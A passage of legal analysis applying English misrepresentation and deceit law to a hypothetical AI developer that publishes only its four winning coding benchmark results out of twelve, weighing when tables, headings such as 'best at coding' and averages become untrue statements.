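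An English court would probably not call the bare table untrue if it appeared on a launch page. However, the argument that readers expect selection excuses only as much selection as they expect. Someone who assumes that the developer dropped only one or two bad results is still mistaken if it dropped eight. A claimant would need evidence that ordinary buyers make that assumption, and there doesn't seem to be any.

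The same table might break the rule in a system card. A chapter headed "Coding evaluations" looks like an account of how the developer tested the model, so readers have more reason to assume that it covers the important tests, particularly if the chapter also discusses the model's weaknesses. The developer could avoid giving that impression by labelling the table "selected results".

Now suppose the developer writes above the table that its model "leads across leading benchmarks". That phrase covers more than the four tests in the table. Most readers would take it to mean that the model wins on all or nearly all of the well-known tests, and the developer knows that it lost on eight out of 12. The statement would be untrue even on Lord Cairns's strict test, because the missing results make it false and not just less impressive. The developer can no longer rely on the fact that readers expect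 a seller to choose which results to display, because they don't expect it to misdescribe the results it is choosing from.

The developer might reply that "across leading benchmarks" only means "on several leading benchmarks", and that four is several. If its staff honestly meant that, they would not be liable in deceit under *Akerhielm*. The same reply would be a weak defence to a claim under the Misrepresentation Act, because few buyers would read the phrase that way.

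The phrase makes the hidden results relevant to whether the statement is true, but it does not make every selective table untrue. If the model had won ten of the twelve benchmarks, the developer could fairly claim to lead across them and still show only four. "Leading" might also be accurate if the eight losses had been on obscure tests that nobody else reports.

The heading "Results on four coding benchmarks" covers only the results shown, but "Best at coding" also makes a claim about the benchmarks left out. A court might dismiss the second heading as sales talk if there were no scores beneath it. A "coding average" calculated from only the four wins is closest to the estimate in the grouse email, because it presents a favourable sample as a figure for the whole. A developer that doesn't want to publish its eight losses can avoid the problem by leaving out both the average and the phrase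 "best at coding".
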